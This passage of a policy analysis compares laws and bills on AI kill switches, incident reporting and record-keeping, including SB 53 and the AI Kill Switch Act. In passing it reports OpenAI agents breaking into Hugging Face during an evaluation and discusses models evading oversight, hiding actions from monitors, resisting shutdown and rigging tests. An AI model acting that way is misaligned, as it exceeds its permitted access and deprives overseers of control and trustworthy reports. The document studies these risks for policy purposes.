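The car must also record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was driving at a given moment, which is likely to be a court's first question. Answering it takes far fewer facts than a log of an agent's tool calls would contain. The regulation lets the recorder overwrite its oldest entries when its memory is full, so an investigator who waits too long may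 find that the relevant ones are gone.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

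The law does not require a shutdown capability, but it does require developers to follow their own published plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI promised in its plan to halt an internal model's output within 35 seconds, it could break the law by failing to maintain that ability. A company that made no such promise would not face that risk, so the rule may discourage specific promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

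SB 53 regulates more of what happens inside companies than the AI Act does. A large developer's plan must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Both requirements would apply even to a model that no customer ever used.

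California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so whether that intrusion was reportable would depend on how one reads the last condition.

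New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows SB 53. Both require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but the RAISE Act gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban, and neither version required a shutdown capability.

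Both laws therefore address only part of answerability. The state learns about plans and serious incidents, but neither law requires a log of what an agent did for a customer, so SB 53 would not have helped the furniture company's finance director even if the company had been in California.

### China, South Korea and Singapore

China's interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, remove it and correct the model. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn them, restrict their use or cut them off, keep records and report the matter. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude systems that a company develops and uses only internally.

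These duties do require stopping something, but only illegal content and conduct, so an agent that bought too many screws would not trigger them. China's Cybersecurity Law is broader. It requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to appoint somebody responsible for cybersecurity. Those logs might record that a purchasing system connected to a supplier at 11.06 p.m., but not why it did.

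South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems used in health care or lending, to have a person manage and supervise it. They must also prepare explanations and keep documents that show what they did to make the system safe. The supervision duty doesn't specify a way to stop the system, but it may imply one, because a person who can't halt a system can't supervise it well. The government has promised at least a year without fines.

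Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary, but it is written specifically for agents, unlike any of the binding rules in the table. It recommends limiting what an agent can reach, making people meaningfully accountable and providing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also describes traceability and auditability as requirements of the framework. The amended AI Act lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the entry creates no duties for agents.

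### Rules that regulators have enforced

Trading rules have the longest record of enforcement. The SEC's 2013 settlement with Knight Capital was its first case under the market access rule. The SEC also objected to the chief executive's annual certificate. In the certificate, he said that Knight had processes to comply, but he did not certify that its controls complied. Requiring an executive's signature had not ensured that the controls worked, but it did identify someone to question about them.

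On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London made a mistake much like the purchasing agent's. He meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The system had shown him 711 warning messages in one pop-up window, which he could dismiss without reading them all.

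In 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of almost £62 million, and Germany's financial regulator fined its European arm about €13 million. Although the trader had stopped the order, the authorities penalised the bank because its earlier controls should have blocked the whole order. A firm can therefore be penalised for poor preventive controls even if it can stop an order once it has started.

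Regulators also penalize companies for record-keeping failures alone. In 2024 FINRA, which polices US brokers, fined Citadel Securities $1 million for inaccurately reporting roughly 42 billion order events to the audit trail. The case did not depend on an algorithm running out of control. NHTSA likewise penalized Cruise for its incomplete reports, not for the crash itself.

The AI laws have barely been tested. The European Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Those questions test whether developers can account for what their models did. The Commission cannot yet test the AI Act's stop button, because the first companies required to provide one have until December 2027.

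## Laws and bills that would give governments a shutdown power

The stop requirements already in force give control to the company that builds or uses a system. In 2026, US politicians proposed that officials also be able to order a company to switch off a model. Neither Congress nor California had enacted such a power by 5 December 2026.

In 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have the means for a prompt "full shutdown" in place before they began training a very large model. The shutdown would have had to cover training and any copies the developer controlled. A separate clause on answerability would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced to them.

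Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A California Assembly analysis of a draft describes its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only", and the final law does not require a shutdown capability.

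### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to have an off switch and would let the government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

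The bill would cover companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development used computing power costing more than $100 million at cloud prices, or operate something built on such a system. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. In the furniture case, the bill would probably cover the AI laboratory but not the software vendor.

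CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference, the computation that produces a model's output
2. end users' access
3. suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk
4. shut the technology down

If the laboratory could suspend individual accounts, it could cut off the vendor without halting other customers' agents. But the bill sets no time limit for any of these steps, and it does not mention sub-agents, an agent's passwords or orders already sent.

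CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a safe state.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition has no minimum level of harm and, read literally, might cover a coding agent that rigs a test to make its program appear to work.

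If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that an incident must already have happened, but broader in that the incident need not have hurt anyone.

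A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must comply with the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. A model could be off for a week before the request is decided. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so either penalty could exceed that amount. But a company would owe no penalty for any "technical defect" it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This could arguably include an off switch that failed in an emergency, so a company might not be penalized for the failure the bill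 is meant to prevent.

### Records without logs, and fines without compensation

After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system collects about its own operation). It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

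The sponsors say these rules would preserve forensic records so that people can learn from failures. But the bill does not require anyone to create those records, so a company that collected no telemetry would have none to preserve. The duty to preserve records also begins only with an order, so a company that halted its own agents promptly might never have that duty. Other laws might still require the company to keep evidence, especially if it expected a lawsuit.

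The department could demand documents and testimony under oath, which would make companies answerable to the government. The bill would do less for victims. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The penalties are for breaking the rules, and the bill creates no liability for harm, so victims would have to rely on existing law for compensation.

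### Whether it would reach the incidents its sponsors cite

Lieu and Moran justify their bill with two events from the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's revenue threshold would probably not have excluded OpenAI, which earned far more than $500 million in 2025. OpenAI could argue that "such technology" means each particular model, and that an unreleased model had no customers and so no revenue. But that reading would exempt even a best-selling model in its first calendar year, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended.

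The exclusion for tests is a more serious problem. Conduct counts as a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI told Roll Call that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" designed to make models attempt advanced attacks, so it could say the whole episode was part of a structured test.

The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. That seems the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a set of 898 prepared tasks is structured. Congress could resolve this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

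Even a clearer definition would not have ended the attack sooner. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably the intruders, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last leftover version of the model. It could already have stopped the tests but had decided in June not to.

In the other event, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access until the department lifted the controls later that month.

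Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the episode exposed enormous government power with no coherent legal standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would set some standards but might not cover a similar case. If researchers bypass a model's safeguard, that alone is not a covered incident, because the model may not have sabotaged, concealed or harmed anything. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could do the same again.

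### Three broader proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

One of the three is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The earlier *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies on safety plans and outside checks. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plans by regulation. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.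 Licensed organisations would assess the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The plan in the July text must explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and decides whether to use a model internally, but it does not have to include a way to shut models down. The text does count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, whereas California's SB 53 counts it only if somebody is injured or killed.

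Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement could keep a dangerous model off the market, but an approved model may still go wrong in use, and someone then has to stop it. A check at release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which an unreleased model helped carry out.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have questioned the decision in June to let the tests continue. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer describes only this one of the three as adding liability, and neither of the others clearly addresses who should compensate a company like Hugging Face. Most of the draft's measures would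 take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

### What California has enacted and what it is considering

Newsom returned to the idea of an off switch two years after his veto. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his order of 18 September as reviving part of the bill he had rejected. The order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), binds only state agencies. It directed one of them to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works.

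In the order, Governor Newsom also asked whether the state should widen its definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control, including the recent ones. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four outside experts who advised on the answers.

Newsom had already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The September order sets deadlines in May and December 2027 for putting both laws into effect. The certified organisations and registered auditors could test an off switch, but neither law requires AI models to have one.

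*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations, released on 18 November, for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and verified procedures for shutting models down. Under them, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

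Under the proposals described in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to work quickly with them to make "real shutdown authority" law.

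Verification is only useful if the verifier is willing to report a failure. A METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, so the panel suggested that the state could choose which auditor examines which company. The choice of auditor matters a good deal for an off switch, because a company can easily arrange a drill that its own system will pass.

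In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. The state could bring that case without a shutdown power, and it would not gain that power by winning.

### Who decides, what goes off and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

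The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult two other officials but does not need a judge's permission. That saves time in an emergency, but it also gives one political appointee power over products that many people rely on. A secretary could use a minor incident as an excuse to punish a company that had criticised the government. The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and the right to go to court offer some protection, though the model would stay off while the company appealed.

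California's plan would add a second authority that could order a shutdown. If a company had no quick way to separate Californian users from everyone else, an order from the state could switch off a model that a hospital in Texas was using. Anthropic's problem with nationality in June shows that this worry is realistic.

Lieu responds that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The events of June support him, since officials stopped two models using a law meant for something else. A power with published conditions and an appeal is better than an improvised one, but only if it replaces it, and his bill would leave officials free to improvise.

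Deciding what to shut off is harder, because one model can serve thousands of customers. A shutdown could itself do harm, a fear reflected in the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An attacker could seize the switch, or an official could use it without knowing which services depend on the model. The bill's milder measures and its rule on suspending single accounts are sensible responses to these risks. They would work best if companies kept a list of the critical services that use their models, which the bill does not require.

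Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for a general AI kill switch in September 2026. UK trading firms already face a narrower requirement, which is that they must be able to cancel their algorithms' orders. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that deep-learning trading algorithms would need extensive testing and tightly monitored limits on risk and losses. A loss limit can stop one program at a known point while the rest of the firm keeps running. Such a limit is much harder to set for a general-purpose model, because its mistakes do not all show up as losses in one account.

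The AI Kill Switch Act is weakest on evidence. It sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred, and it does not require companies to keep detailed records. Some incidents, such as a model hiding an action from its monitor, may be visible only in such records, so the department could find it hardest to justify an order against a company with poor logs.

In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that leading AI companies can shut their systems down. The release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies with such systems to win more customers.

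These are good arguments for requiring companies to have an off switch, but much weaker ones for letting a cabinet secretary order its use. Most of the objections concern the power to give that order, so Congress could require the switch while it worked out the details of the power. A working switch would also be useful to the company's own staff, who will usually notice trouble before the government does.

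A shutdown order also has to work in practice. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators might keep it going. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If a company refused to cooperate, officials' realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to stop it.

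Gleb Tsipursky makes a different criticism in CalMatters' *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), arguing that safety rules should cover delegated authority, meaning what an agent may do for someone without asking. Such a rule would have helped the furniture company more than any government shutdown power. A spending limit could have blocked the first order for screws, and with a record of who had set the limit, the finance director would have known whom to question.

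### Models that no developer can switch off

A shutdown order to the developer of an open-weight model would stop only the copies the developer runs, not those other people have downloaded. The proposals could still affect open-weight models at other points.

| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it could do about copies that others run |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's model |
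| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not law | Could reach a large company that hosts the model for others, but not a private copy |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill; not law | The July text treats releasing weights as a change that calls for a risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed; not law | The government could refuse approval before the model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Evaluators might find dangers before release; liability would help only if it covered downloaded copies |
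| California's November recommendations | Proposals; not law | Independent tests could find dangers before release; shutdown procedures cover companies' own models |

The AI Kill Switch Act is unclear about whether it covers open-weight developers. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", which may or may not include a download page. CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could try to include open-weight developers. But if "shut down such technology" meant shutting down every copy, no open-weight developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models. Congress should decide openly whether to impose such a ban instead of leaving it to a definition.

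Checks before release are more promising, because a developer can no longer withhold every copy after release. But a regulator that refused approval would deny the model to researchers and small companies as well as to criminals, and it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

Governments could also control the chips that AI models run on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation would stop any model on those chips, whoever had developed it. But the scheme would not affect chips already in use, and whoever issued the authorisations could also stop much harmless computing.

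A company that runs its own agent on an open-weight model can stop it without any of this. Axios also describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Because it acts on credentials, it should work whichever model the agent uses. The furniture company could have used something like it at 2 a.m., but it would not help against a copy running on a criminal's own computers.
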